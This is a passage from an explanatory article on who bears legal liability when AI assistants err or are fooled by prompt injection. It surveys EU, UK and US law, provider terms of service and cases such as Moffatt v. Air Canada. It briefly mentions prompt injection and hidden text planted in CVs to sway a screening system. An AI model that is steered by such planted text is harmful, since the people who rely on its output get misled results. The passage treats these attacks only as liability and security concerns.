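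Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland keep more of the American text. They disclaim security and availability and cap liability at six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater. But the cap doesn't apply to death or injury caused by negligence, to fraud, or to anything else the law forbids limiting, including a consumer's right to a service of satisfactory quality.

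This comparison is the best evidence that the harshest clauses aren't technically necessary, since OpenAI still offers ChatGPT in Europe without a $100 liability cap. The comparison also supports the providers' narrower point, because even the European terms require care, not a perfect result.

A consumer may still struggle to work out what she is entitled to, because she can learn little from a clause that applies "to the fullest extent permissible" under the law unless she knows the law. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights. Birhane also cites earlier research showing that people don't understand such legally binding terms well.

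### Which laws reach a hosted service

Many older rules were written for physical goods and fit poorly when a customer sends a request to a distant server and gets text back.

| Law | Does it cover a hosted AI service? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | Compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only as the remote part of a product | Security duties, backed by fines |
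| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, backed by fines |
| GDPR | Yes, if it handles personal data | Compensation for financial loss and distress |
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Yes, for consumers | A repeat or repair of the service, a price reduction, sometimes damages |
| US implied warranties | Often not | Damages, unless the seller has validly disclaimed them |

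The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they weren't careless. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. No contract term can exclude or limit this liability.

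A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. If a hacker exploits a flaw in a smart lamp's app and makes the lamp overheat, the maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker. The maker may also be liable for failing to supply a security update. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists based on evidence that it is likely.

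Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which providers and government agencies have warned about for years. A provider would do better to argue that people aren't entitled to expect complete resistance to such attacks, and the same warnings would support that argument.

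Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The furniture shop could not recover its lost sofa sales, and a shopper whose address leaked could not claim for the leak alone.

Courts have yet to decide whether the directive covers wrong advice. Suppose the assistant tells a shopper in France that her lamp is safe, and the lamp then sets fire to her curtains. The lamp's maker may be liable. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product", so the assistant's provider could argue that its answer was information. The shopper could reply that the software was defective because it produced dangerous answers.

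The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Makers must assess the risks, deliver products without known exploitable flaws, and fix new ones during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Most of the regulation applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

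The Act mostly doesn't cover a service that runs entirely on the provider's servers. It covers such a service only as "remote data processing", when a product's maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. If the shop released a phone app with a built-in assistant, the Act could cover the app and the part of the shop's server that makes it work. It would not cover the existing assistant, which reads a mailbox and isn't sold to anyone. A customer can't claim compensation under the Act, but a breach of its safety requirements could help her prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

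Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their use. Their makers must state how accurate they are and take measures against attacks such as tampering with training data. The requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as lifts.

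Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so a system that scores CVs, like the one in the NCSC's example of hidden text, would have to meet the standard, while an assistant that answers questions about lamps would not. Even for high-risk systems, legislators chose the word "appropriate" over "complete". This avoids demanding the impossible but leaves regulators and standards bodies to decide how much resistance to prompt injection is enough.

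The GDPR covers some harm that the product rules don't. A shopper whose data leaks because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. A liability cap in the contract between the shop and its provider doesn't bind her, because she isn't a party to that contract.

The regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, and a leak doesn't automatically prove a violation. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023, in a case over the theft of millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It also ruled that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as harm. This is a sensible compromise because nobody can make these systems perfectly secure. The shop would have to explain why a model that reads strangers' emails had access to every order,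 but it wouldn't have to show that its assistant was impossible to fool.

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a company that provides a service to a consumer to use reasonable care and skill. Digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. A paid chatbot has features of both a service and digital content, and the boundary between them isn't settled, but the company can't contract out of either set of duties. A contract term also doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. No company can exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

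The furniture shop isn't a consumer, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 gives British businesses some protection against standard terms, because a court can strike out an unreasonable limit on liability. In deciding what is unreasonable, the court can consider whether the stronger company could have bought insurance, so the argument about correlated claims could matter. But Anthropic applies Irish law to its British customers and sends disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Choosing foreign law usually takes a contract outside the 1977 Act, unless the main purpose of that choice was to evade it.

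In American law, the implied warranties come from the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. Courts have often applied it to packaged software but tend to treat hosted software as a service. Even where the code applies, the words "as is" normally remove the implied warranties. A seller can also exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, as it is presumed to be when consumer goods injure someone. The federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act stops a company that gives a written warranty from disclaiming the implied ones, but only for tangible consumer products.

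Claims for injury may be more likely to succeed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old user's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas and expressions in it. This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. The case settled before trial, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

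Few cases of this kind test the contracts, partly because the contracts keep disputes out of court. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms both require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. OpenAI's American consumers must also arbitrate unless they opt out within 30 days, and they can't join a class action, so someone with a $100 claim has little reason to pursue it alone.

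### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned a business that used the chatbot, not the company that made it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

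Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

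The ruling doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it concerned a loss of a few hundred dollars. It also didn't require the airline to guarantee its chatbot's answers, because liability depended on the airline's failure to take reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known errors would have had a better defence.

The furniture shop could face much the same claim if the lamp buyer relied on the wrong return date. It could try to pass the cost on to its provider, but Anthropic doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate. It also requires customers to judge whether an output needs human review and to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The shop, rather than Anthropic, would probably have to pay for the lamp. Using the fixed sentence with a return date calculated by ordinary code is therefore a legal precaution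 as well as a technical one.
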